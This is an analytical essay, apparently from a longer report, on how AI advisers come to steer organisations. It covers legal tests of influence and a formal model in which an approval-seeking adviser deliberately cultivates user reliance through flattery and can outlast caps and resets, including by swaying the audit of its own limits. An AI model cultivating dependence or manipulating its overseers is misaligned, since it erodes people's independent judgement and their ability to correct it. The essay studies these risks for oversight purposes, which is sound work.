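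In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, board committees and outside experts. When directors rely on an expert, they must reasonably believe that the matter is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Directors who meet these conditions have made the decision themselves, even if they followed the expert's advice in every detail.

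In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court refused the protection of section 141(e) to the directors of Trans Union, a transport company. They had approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a twenty-minute talk by the chief executive. They had no written valuation and did not ask how he had arrived at the price. The case suggests asking whether any board that follows an AI adviser could explain why it thought the adviser's output was worth relying on.

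### Why these rules do not reach an AI system

An AI system cannot be a shadow director because it is not a legal person, as an individual or a company is. A court couldn't disqualify it or order it to repay creditors. Delaware is stricter about formal directors, who must be human beings. Its protection for directors who rely on experts also refers to persons, so to use that protection, a director who had followed an AI system's output would probably have to name the officer who presented it or the supplier who vouched for it.

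The supplier is a legal person, so a creditor might argue that it had directed the board through its product. Under Morritt's approach, it would not matter that the supplier never thought of the product's output as instructions. The creditor would still have to show that the output was the supplier's communication, which is difficult if the supplier's staff never saw it. The supplier could also claim the exception for professional advice, which is easy to justify for a solicitor, who owes her client a duty of care and can lose her licence. A software company whose terms disclaim responsibility for the output has a weaker claim to the exception in principle, however a court might interpret the wording.

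Most of Morritt's method would suit an AI adviser well if the legal definition did not include the word "person". An auditor can compare a year of recommendations with a year of decisions, and give little weight to the label "decision support" or to what the directors thought they were doing. But Morritt also required the decisions to result from the advice, and a board that agreed with its adviser forty times out of forty might have reached the same view alone.

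### When a score is the decision

Data protection law regulates the organisations that use personal data, so it can cover decisions made by an AI system without treating the system as a legal person. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It has exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. An organisation might try to avoid the article by having a person issue a decision that a machine has in effect already made.

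The EU's Court of Justice considered one version of this question in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), known as the *SCHUFA* case after a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA also said that lenders made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

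The judges held that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, they reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender generally wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The ruling has a narrow factual basis. It relies on the German court's description of how banks behave (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judges set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. They also did not ask whether the banks would have refused the same people anyway, so the criterion can be met where different advice would have changed little. The finding concerned only low scores. If banks refuse nearly everyone with a low score but still examine everyone with a high one, the agency can block loans but not grant them. An auditor should therefore measure reliance on favourable and unfavourable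 recommendations separately.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. That would loosen the restriction but leave open how much weight a score must carry before it counts as the decision.

### The reviewers in Kraków

*SCHUFA* concerned two organisations, one that scored and one that decided. Earlier in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had considered a case against Uber, which did both. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and told the court that its risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after the software raised a signal. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 case summary, nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers. The court also had no examples or figures of the team talking to a driver before deciding whether to make a temporary block permanent. It concluded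 that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". TaxiPoint, a trade publication, reported that Uber had also failed to make the reviewers' qualifications clear.

The court thus expected the company to prove what its reviewers had done. Including a human step in the procedure was not enough without evidence of who carried it out, what they knew and how they reached their conclusions.

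The drivers were asking for information, and they would be entitled to an explanation if the decisions were automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on three rulings the court gave on the same day, notes that it largely granted their requests. One of the three concerned the taxi platform Ola, whose drivers wanted to know about their fraud scores, their earnings profiles and how it allocated rides. WageIndicator reports that in that case too, the court required human oversight to be more than a token act. Which decisions count is still disputed. In a claim brought in 2026, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber breaches Article 22 both by setting pay automatically and by allocating rides automatically.

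### Meaningful human involvement

UK law now treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so token involvement does not count. This test comes from section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Anyone applying it must consider how far the decision rests on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). Ministers can also make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that define particular kinds of involvement as meaningful or not.

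Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition on automated decisions to a more permissive system of safeguards, in effect since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now let software make most significant decisions about people, with tighter restrictions where it uses sensitive data such as health records. It must tell the people affected, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. The boundary between advising and deciding still matters, because an organisation that wrongly believes a person is deciding will not provide these safeguards.

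The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, proposes in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that the person involved in a decision should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome. Under the draft, they must be involved in every case, before the decision takes effect. Spot checks are insufficient because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count either, because that work is finished before anyone applies. The ICO consulted on the draft until 29 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office opened consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling* (2026), and plans to draw on it for a statutory code of practice.

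The ICO has also examined how employers use recruitment software. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers described their tools as decision support, but that the evidence pointed to solely automated decisions. In one case study, the software marks candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review every score, but she reads only the green files and some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated, even though she clicks the reject button herself.

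Of all these authorities, this finding comes closest to describing drift. The employers had told managers to review the scores and select candidates themselves, but the managers stopped reviewing the scores because there were too many applications. The finding also shows that the answer depends on which decision one examines. An employer who looks at the decision to hire will find a person making it, but a rejected candidate will look at the decision to reject, to which the manager added nothing.

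The same Act contains a much weaker criterion for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The decisions of the manager who glanced at the red files would not meet this criterion, because the manager had that opportunity every time.

### The EU's rule on oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. High-risk systems include most of those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or to miss what the system does not flag. A separate article requires organisations using the systems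 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties concern what people are able to do, so a bank could meet them with a loan officer who was free to overrule the system but never did. They are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

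### AI systems with a title

A few organisations have given an AI system an official position before anyone had shown that the system influenced them. In February 2024 International Holding Company (IHC), an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, announced that a system called Aiden Insight would sit on its board as a non-voting observer. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant on a government website, as a minister responsible for public procurement. A month later Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member.

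This is the reverse of drift, in which a system gains influence without a title. Morritt gave labels little weight in *Deverell*, and they deserve little here. On a board of nine, one member's vote decides a simple-majority vote only when the other eight split evenly. An observer with no vote would have far more influence if the directors adopted all its forecasts. In Albania, the presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, Diella, so formal authority stayed with a person. To show that Diella had influence, an investigator would need to find tenders that went to different bidders because of it. The announcement of its appointment identified none.

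An open appointment has one advantage over drift, which is that everybody knows which system to watch. The title might make officials more reluctant to contradict the system, but evidence of that would have to come from their decisions.

### One refused loan

The criteria are easier to compare if we imagine that all these rules apply to one bank. A baker applies for a personal loan of £12,000. A credit agency's AI system gives her 41 points out of 100. The bank's directors have set a minimum of 50, and for three years they have changed it whenever the agency recommended a change. A loan officer looks at the score and the application for forty seconds and refuses the loan. He may lend to anyone, but last year the bank refused 970 of the 1,000 applicants who scored below the minimum. The bank can end its contract with the agency at a month's notice.

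| Criterion | Result for the baker's loan |
|---|---|
| Shadow director: on whose directions are the directors accustomed to act? | Possibly the agency's, as regards the minimum score, unless its advice is professional. The AI system cannot qualify. |
| US securities law: who has the power to direct management and policies? | Not the agency, since the bank can leave. |
| Delaware: did the directors rely on a carefully chosen expert in good faith? | If so, the minimum score is their own decision. |
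| *SCHUFA*: does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Yes, with 97% refused. The score is the decision. |
| UK data protection: was there meaningful human involvement? | Probably not, in forty seconds. |
| UK intelligence services: did a person have an opportunity to influence the decision? | Yes, so it was not entirely automated. |
| EU AI Act: could the overseer understand and disregard the output? | Yes, if he had the training. He need not have done so. |

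The ICO's draft guidance allows for simple rules that people set in advance, such as a shop's list of the payment cards it accepts. The bank might argue that people similarly made the decision about the baker when its directors chose the minimum score of 50, but her score is an evaluation of her that no director made.

Suppose the officer had instead spent half an hour on her accounts, weighed them against the score and then refused. That would probably satisfy the British requirement for human involvement. That care would not affect a finding that the directors were accustomed to follow the agency, because Morritt did not require them to act mechanically. The two laws treat careful agreement differently because data protection law protects the applicant, who needs somebody to consider her case, while the law on shadow directors protects the public, including a failed company's creditors,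 by identifying who influenced the board. For an auditor, the half-hour is good evidence that the officer did some work, but it doesn't establish that he would have refused her if the system had given her 60.

A change to the contract could matter more than anything the officer did. If the bank signed a five-year contract that let the agency set the minimum score, the agency would have contractual power over lending policy, even though the baker's file would be the same. Such power is the kind of evidence the American definition requires.

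## A model of advice that gains weight with use

A board becomes accustomed to following its adviser over time, and the legal tests include little about how the habit forms. Oberman treats the habit as a number that changes with every exchange. He is responding to an old idea in AI safety called boxing, which is that a system able only to answer questions can do little harm because people are free to ignore it. He objects that even if people are free to ignore any one answer, they may come to follow a growing share of the answers over a thousand exchanges.

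### How reliance grows and fades

Suppose a buyer at the wholesaler restocks copper pipe every week. Without advice, she would ask three suppliers for quotations, but her AI adviser recommends reordering from last week's supplier. In Oberman's model, she follows the recommendation with probability ε, the influence coefficient, and otherwise does what she would have done without the adviser. If ε is 0.2, she follows the recommendation about one week in five.

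Each week's message also affects ε for the following week. Her reliance grows if the message flatters her or leaves her needing another, but not if it gives a plain answer. Reliance fades a little while she works using her own judgment.

The rule for the next round is

ε(t+1) = (1 − δ)ε(t) + η(1 − ε(t))

where

- ε(t) is the influence coefficient in round t, between 0 and 1;
- δ is the fraction of existing reliance that fades each round;
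- η is the strength with which the round's message builds reliance, and is zero for a plain answer;
- 1 − ε(t) is the independence she has left, so the same message adds less to the reliance of someone who already relies heavily on the adviser.

If ε is 0.20, δ is 0.05 and η is 0.10, the buyer's reliance fades from 0.20 to 0.19, then rises by 0.08 to 0.27. The next round takes it to about 0.33. The increases shrink until the reliance she gains equals the reliance she loses, which happens when η(1 − ε) = δε. The steady state is therefore ε = η/(η + δ), here two thirds. Each round closes a fraction η + δ of the remaining distance, here 15%. If both rates were a tenth as large, she would end up at the same two thirds but take about ten times as long. With no fading, ε would approach 1 under constant cultivation.

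### What a person can still guarantee

Oberman measures a person's power by what she can still secure whatever the adviser says. She chooses how to act when she isn't following advice, and the adviser then sends the messages that would be worst for her. The best result she can be sure of under those conditions is her guarantee. In symbols,

W(x, ε) = max over π of min over σ of V(x, ε, π, σ)

where x is her situation, π her way of acting, σ the adviser's choice of messages, and V the value of what follows, judged by a given goal. Her power is the full set of these guarantees, one for every goal she might have. This turns the idea of non-domination into a number, because it counts what the adviser could do to her even if it never does.

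Suppose getting three quotations is worth 1 to the buyer and a lazy reorder is worth 0. Alone, she gets 1 every week. With an adviser that always recommends reordering, she gets 1 − ε on average, and no other messages could leave her worse off, so 1 − ε is her guarantee. With a kinder adviser that always recommended three quotations, she would get 1 every week, but her guarantee would still be 1 − ε. Oberman therefore measures actual loss separately, giving an adviser credit for the good it does. By this measure, the kinder adviser has caused her no loss, although she has less protection if its advice changes.

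Higher reliance never raises the guarantee, because a more influential adviser can imitate a less influential one. For example, an adviser with an ε of 0.5 can exactly reproduce the effect of one with an ε of 0.2 by sending the same messages 40% of the time and otherwise recommending whatever the buyer was about to do. The buyer then follows the original messages in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of rounds, as she would with the less influential adviser. The more influential adviser can therefore do any harm the less influential one can, and may be able to do worse.

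The argument depends on what Oberman calls the echo condition, that the adviser can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. Without it, a person's extra reliance can make the adviser less successful. For example, an adviser that could recommend only "reorder", but earned approval when the buyer got three quotations, would do worse as she became more obedient. The condition is reasonable for a chatbot, which can recommend nearly anything, but it may fail for a tool that chooses from a short fixed menu.

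### Answering or cultivating

So far ε rises only if the adviser sends messages that build reliance. To find out when it would, Oberman supposes that the adviser earns approval each round and chooses between a plain answer and a cultivating message. A round's approval is

q + αε

where q is approval for the content and α is the extra approval that comes with full reliance, since a user who has stopped second-guessing tends to rate the same answer more highly. (This α is unrelated to the overlap of interests in Aghion and Tirole's model.) The cultivating message is slightly less useful, so it earns c less than the plain answer.

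Future approval counts for less than present approval. The discount factor γ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, so at γ = 0.95 the next round counts 95% as much as this one, and the adviser in effect looks about twenty rounds ahead. Oberman calls γ patience, but he treats it mainly as a feature of the deployment, meaning how much the system remembers and how long the relationship lasts.

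Take a user with no reliance and no fading. One cultivating message costs c now. It raises ε by η, which adds αη to approval in every later round, and those additions are worth αηγ/(1 − γ) today. Cultivating pays if that exceeds c, and rearranging gives the patience threshold. With fading included, the threshold is

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

Below it, an adviser that maximises approval always gives the plain answer, and any reliance the user already has dies away. Above it, cultivating pays at first but not indefinitely. Each message costs the same c while converting less of the user's remaining independence, so there is a stopping point,

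ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ)

If reliance doesn't fade, the adviser's best plan is to cultivate from the first round until ε reaches this level and answer plainly from then on. If it does fade, the formula gives only an upper bound. Oberman computed several such cases without proving a general rule, and in each one reliance settled below the bound. In the case with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser never stops cultivating and ε approaches two thirds.

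If a supplier keeps whichever version of its product customers rate best over a year, it could end up selling one that encourages them to rely on it, even if nobody asked for that.

### Fifteen rounds or sixteen

In his main example, Oberman sets α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, with no fading. The patience threshold is then 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. At γ = 0.9, one cultivating message produces later approval worth 0.09, less than the 0.1 lost by sending it. At γ = 0.95, it produces 0.19.

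If the relationship ends after a fixed number of rounds and the next one starts from zero reliance, the number of rounds can decide whether cultivation is worthwhile. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message sent in the first round can benefit the system only in the 14 later rounds, whose discounted value is 0.097. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102. Cultivation is therefore worthwhile in sessions of 16 rounds but not 15, even though the system and its reward are the same.

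The harm does not jump at that point. In a session of 16 rounds only the first cultivating message pays, and it raises ε to just 0.01. By the same arithmetic, an adviser in sessions of 50 rounds would cultivate 27 times and reach about 0.24. Without resets it would stop at about 0.47, after 64 rounds. The formulas also show how much depends on patience:

| Patience γ | Cultivation stops at ε of about | After how many rounds | Shortest session in which it pays |
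|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Never starts | – | None |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 64 | 16 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 | 12 rounds |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 459 | 12 rounds |

A very patient adviser ends up with nearly as much influence as if it acted directly. The adviser stops of its own accord, but this is little comfort because by then it already has that influence.

Fading, by contrast, makes cultivating reliance much less worthwhile for the adviser. If the user loses 5% of her reliance each round, the threshold rises to 0.952, so cultivation is no longer worthwhile at γ = 0.95. If she loses 10%, it is never worthwhile, however patient the adviser is. These figures depend on invented values of α, c and η, so they don't justify limiting a real product to 15 exchanges. The model is more useful for showing that building reliance can be worthwhile in one deployment of a system but not in another, and that an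 evaluator who tests only short conversations would see just one of these cases.

### What a check, a cap and a reset achieve

Oberman proves that the buyer's initial reliance on the adviser, the probability ε that she acts on a message, does not by itself limit her eventual loss, apart from the trivial limit that she can't lose more than everything. Testing that reliance before launch is therefore not enough. An evaluator might confirm that the buyer currently ignores the adviser and that no single message can shift her behaviour by more than ε. The first result goes out of date because the adviser's messages change ε, and every message passes the second test automatically because she acts on it only with probability ε. To certify the adviser, the evaluator would also have to consider how long the relationship lasts. The theorem does not show whether any particular deployment will do much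 damage.

A cap keeps ε below a fixed level whatever happens in the conversations. In the buyer's case, a cap of 0.1 means she can lose the careful purchase in at most one week in ten. In general the protection is weaker, because one bad decision can damage everything that follows. The most she can lose from her guarantee is the cap divided by (1 − γ)², while the most she could have had is 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.95, any cap of 0.05 or more therefore leaves her with no guarantee in the general case. A cap may also leave the adviser with just as much reason to cultivate until ε reaches the cap.

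A reset returns ε to a starting level after a set number of rounds. If sessions are short enough, the gains from cultivation can't make up for its losses, so the incentive disappears. But a reset doesn't limit the reliance that could build up within a session for other reasons. In the example, sixteen rounds of constant cultivation could raise ε from 0 to about 0.14 for a new user, and from 0.5 to about 0.57 for a user who starts each session at 0.5.

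The formal result fits practice least well where Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe. If the adviser's record of past conversations were deleted, the buyer would still be in the habit of agreeing with the adviser. The wipe would lower ε only to the extent that her reliance depended on that record. Giving the buyer's job to somebody who had never used the adviser would come closer to what the theorem assumes.

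None of these safeguards undoes a decision that the adviser has already brought about. Suppose an adviser recommends every week that a firm sell its only warehouse, which the managers would never do unprompted, and a cap holds ε at 0.05, so the adviser has a 5% chance of getting the sale each week. The chance that the firm still owns the warehouse after fifty weeks is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. Resets don't solve this either, because each new session gives the adviser another chance to build reliance and get the sale. After a sale, a reset may make the managers as independent as they were at the start, but it doesn't recover the warehouse.

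### Does approval reward reliance?

The incentive to cultivate depends on α. If reliant users gave no extra approval, the patience threshold would be 1 and cultivation would never be worthwhile. Oberman assumes this extra approval exists, and the available evidence for it is indirect.

*Who's in Charge?* found that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were still above average where conversations showed that users had adopted false beliefs, which suggests that those users may not have noticed. They were well below average where users had judged or acted against their own values, often with regret. The researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts what people will like and serves as a reward in training. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers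 to prompts designed to invite disempowering replies did not change the share of such replies much. The training signal may therefore favour disempowering replies less than raw ratings suggest. Neither test isolates α, which would require comparing how the same person rates the same answer before and after she comes to rely on the adviser.

The incentive also arises only if the reward extends over many rounds. A rating for one conversation is weak evidence of whether the user will be easier to please next month. Renewals and long-term usage figures are closer to the reward Oberman has in mind, so an auditor could reasonably ask a supplier which of these measures it uses to choose between versions.

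### Does reliance depend on the quality of the advice?

In the model, the style of a message changes reliance, but the quality of the advice does not. Style seems to matter somewhat in practice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which 1,364 people discussed personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI system, or with none. Compared with the neutral system, flattery narrowed the gap between people's inclination to consult AI and to consult friends and family by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. This small effect appeared early and then persisted, which looks more like a quick approach to a steady state than a long, gradual increase. The trial measured whom people would ask, which may differ from whose advice they would take.

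The quality of advice also affects how much people rely on it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that people who learned the right answers afterwards adjusted their reliance to match the adviser's reliability. But when the adviser was consistently unhelpful, reliance fell to around chance only among people who had been very confident in their own answers. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad reasons.

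Oberman leaves the quality of advice out of his model because he wants a guarantee that holds however good or bad the advice is. The model therefore doesn't predict well what happens with a weather service, whose users find out the next day whether the forecast was right. It suits the wholesaler better, because the firm never sees how customers would have responded to prices it didn't charge.

Data from ordinary use show that reliance grows, but not why. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) found that people increasingly ask language models to settle subjective personal questions, and that they underestimate how often they do it. New users of Anthropic's coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share passes 40% by the 750th session, according to Resilient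 Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. If that share were ε and nothing faded, η would be roughly 0.0004 per session, about a twenty-fifth of the value in Oberman's example. But approving actions in advance is a rough proxy for ε, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting than most from the start.

### Plans, goals and skill

The buyer in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, but real people also learn from advice. A driver told to turn left may infer that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who draws such inferences can guarantee herself at least as much as someone who doesn't, but never more than she could guarantee on her own. He leaves open whether her guarantee falls steadily as ε rises. When ε is 1, the inferences no longer help because she never acts on her own plan.

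Advice can also influence people through what they learn from it, which ε doesn't measure. If an adviser gave the buyer false delivery times, she could reason carefully from them and choose the wrong supplier. An investigator who looked only for obedience would miss this influence.

The model also holds constant what the person wants and how well she works alone. If the buyer came to think that quotations were a waste of time, her first-day baseline would no longer describe her aims. If she forgot how to get them, neither a cap nor a reset could restore the skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how this loss of skill can lead to near-total reliance. People delegate more as the AI outperforms them, and they lose the skills they stop practising. This happens without any incentive on the adviser's side, so removing the reward for cultivation would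 not rule out drift.

### From one person to a committee

Oberman's guarantees cover one person and one adviser. What follows extends his model by reasoning, and he has proved none of it.

Reliance on an adviser could spread among colleagues even when the adviser's messages do nothing to build it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who repeatedly choose to solve a problem alone, accept an AI answer unchecked, or check it. When they only learned from each other's experience, their trust became more alike but no higher on average. When seeing others skip checks made skipping more attractive, the rate of checking fell from 29% to 0.2% as this social pressure increased. In a version with a poor AI system and hard tasks, making checks easier raised the rate only from 4% to 12%, while making them highly visible raised it to nearly 100%. Biswas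 did not fit the simulation to data, so the direction of these results matters more than the figures. In Oberman's equation, the buyer's η would be above zero whenever she could see her colleagues reordering without checking.

Majority voting can reduce or amplify the effect of reliance on an adviser. Suppose that an adviser recommends a merger that all nine members of a board would have rejected alone, and that each member independently follows the advice with probability ε. The merger needs five votes, so it passes less than 0.1% of the time if ε is 0.1, about 10% if ε is 0.3 and about 90% if ε is 0.7. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the same S-shaped curve for majority votes. The board is therefore less likely than a single director to follow the adviser when ε is below one half, and more likely when ε is above it.

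That protection mostly disappears when opinion is already divided. If the board would have voted five to four against the merger, the adviser needs to win over only one of the five opponents, and at an ε of 0.1 it succeeds 41% of the time. A committee that is hard to push into something absurd can therefore still be easy to push on the questions it finds difficult.

The calculation also assumes that members decide independently whether to follow the advice, which is probably false because they read the same AI-written briefing. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent voters a group is equivalent to when its members share causes of error: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of members and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If following bad advice counts as the error, nine directors with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones.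 With a correlation of 1, either all of them follow or none do, and the merger that everyone would have rejected passes 30% of the time at an ε of 0.3, just as it would with one director.

Both safeguards also get harder to apply. Replacing a director resets one person's reliance, but the newcomer learns what is normal from eight colleagues who already rely on the adviser. A cap works in the model because the conversations can't change it, but in an organisation, as Oberman concedes, the people who enforce a cap use AI too. If an audit committee asks the board's adviser whether the board relies on it too heavily, the adviser can influence the cap as well as the board's reliance.

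## Identifying what moves an organisation from consulting to following

Oberman's model combines everything that strengthens reliance on an adviser into a single rate, η. In a real organisation, several pressures contribute to that rate, and most would operate even if the adviser gained nothing from that reliance. Each pressure leaves different traces, so an investigator can look for them separately.

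### Speed, and checks that find nothing

Checking takes time, and a rival can save that time by not checking. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which management consultants using GPT-4 finished their tasks 25% faster. Suppose a tender takes eight hours to draft and four to check. Drafting 25% faster cuts the total from twelve hours to ten, and skipping the check as well cuts it to six. The faster drafting becomes, the more a firm can gain on its rivals by checking less.

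Whether competition rewards an organisation for following AI advice without checking it depends on who bears the losses from mistakes, and when. A wholesaler that overprices a valve may lose the order the same week. A lender that stops checking its AI adviser's loan approvals can look more efficient than its rivals for years, until the loans go bad. The evidence for this competitive pressure is mostly testimony. ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* reports that 59% of the UK business leaders in one survey thought their colleagues' use of AI had raised expectations of fast or instant decisions, and 62% said they had too little time to analyse data before a decision was due. An observer might notice the pressure when a firm justifies a shorter review by citing a competitor's turnaround time but no error rate.

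A good record also weakens the case for checking. Suppose a check that catches every error costs £20 of an analyst's time, and a missed error costs £2,000. Checking is worthwhile if the adviser is wrong more than 1% of the time. If its error rate falls to 0.2%, the analyst is right to stop. But the firm knew the error rate only because she was checking, so if it later rose to 5%, nobody would find out.

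In the classic experiment on this, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), professional recruiters assessed job applications with AI systems of different quality. Those with the better system spent less time and effort on the applications, and judged them less accurately, than those with the worse one. Both systems were primitive by today's standards, but people can relax their scrutiny with any adviser that seems good enough.

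*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a more recent case, a sepsis-prediction model already in clinical use. Outside researchers tested it and found that it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Clinicians can recognise a prediction that plainly contradicts what they see at the bedside, but routine use hadn't revealed how badly the model did overall. An auditor should therefore ask when somebody last measured the adviser's accuracy. If that was two years ago, the checks have probably lapsed.

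Sometimes there are too many decisions for a person to check. If the wholesaler's pricing manager spent ten seconds on each of her 40,000 prices, every Monday's list would take her 111 hours. She has to read a selection, which the system chooses.

Reading only a selection can work well. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support cut scan-reading work by 44% and raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. The researchers also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings, which would have risen if lighter reading were missing more of them, and found no increase. The wholesaler has no equivalent count. To judge whether its reviewers have too many decisions to check, an auditor can divide their working hours by the number of decisions they approve, then ask how the firm would learn about a bad decision that nobody read.

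### Skill lost through disuse

People who stop practising a task may lose the ability to do it, and then they can't check the adviser even if they have time. The best-known evidence is a Polish study of colonoscopy published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology* in 2025. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After AI became routine, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, because the study is a single before-and-after comparison and something other than lost skill may have changed in between.

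A newer trial points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was about the same as their first, so they had neither lost skill nor kept the improvement they made with AI.

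This result makes it less likely that a period of working with AI damages a doctor's ability to spot polyps, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The margin of error for the experienced doctors extends down to about 23%, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, although much of AI's benefit in an earlier randomised trial came from small adenomas.

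Both studies also test a mild form of disuse, since the doctors still steered the instrument and watched the screen themselves while the software pointed things out. At the wholesaler, the analysts stopped setting prices and two of them left, so the firm lost skill faster than any individual forgot it. The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* reports that half of more than 70 senior executives polled by Boston Consulting Group said critical skills were eroding in their organisations, though nobody tested the skills. David Martin of Boston Consulting Group suggests an easy sign to look for, which is that people who have read only an AI summary cannot answer follow-up questions about it.

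### A chief executive with two places to ask

People can ask an AI adviser for help without taking up a colleague's time or showing that colleague what they don't know. In a survey by SurveyMonkey (2026) and CNBC, one in four workers who use AI had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. The survey found no signs of overreliance, and asking AI first may save everybody time on routine questions. But colleagues who no longer hear the questions also lose the chance to object to what is being planned.

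Ferreira and Li analyse the most consequential version of this choice. In their model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and assesses it, then checks her work. If she finds that her assessment was wrong, she can take the problem to the board or consult an AI system in private. She has no time to check the AI system's answer.

The board gives better advice, but asking for it exposes her failure, and the directors may replace her. She asks them only if

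(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B ≥ κw + B

where

- 1 − η is the probability that the board solves the problem (this η is unrelated to Oberman's);
- κ is the probability that the AI system solves it;
- w is her bonus if the decision turns out well;
- B is the value to her of keeping the job;
- π is the probability that the board is willing to dismiss her, which depends on how independent its members are.

The left side is what she can expect from asking the board, and the right side is what she can expect from asking the AI system, which keeps her secret. The condition simplifies to π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w/B. When the AI system is better, the board must be more lenient for her to confide in its members.

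In their graphs, Ferreira and Li assume that the board solves 60% of the problems she can't and that her job is worth 0.048 to her. Without AI, the shareholders do best with a bonus of 0.04 and a board that is willing to dismiss her half the time. Suppose she then gets an AI system that solves 20% of those problems, and the board stays as it is. Asking the board is worth 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.048 = 0.048 to her, while asking the AI system is worth 0.2 × 0.04 + 0.048 = 0.056. She therefore consults the AI system instead of the board, even though the board solves three times as many of the problems.

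The shareholders can win her back only by choosing a friendlier board. A friendlier board makes her job safer, so they can also pay her less. Using the values from the graphs, the formulas give:

| | No AI | AI solves 20% of the problems she can't | The same AI also improves her own work by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board willing to dismiss her | 50% | 28% | 23% |
| Bonus for a good decision | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
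| Chance that she is replaced | 25% | 14% | 8% |

The chief executive ends up no better off, because her lower pay cancels out her extra job security. The AI system's ability to solve problems by itself lowers the firm's value, because shareholders more often have to keep a chief executive they would like to replace. Its ability to improve the chief executive's own work raises the firm's value but still weakens the board. Giving the directors AI as well softens these effects, but reverses them only if AI helps the directors considerably more than it helps her.

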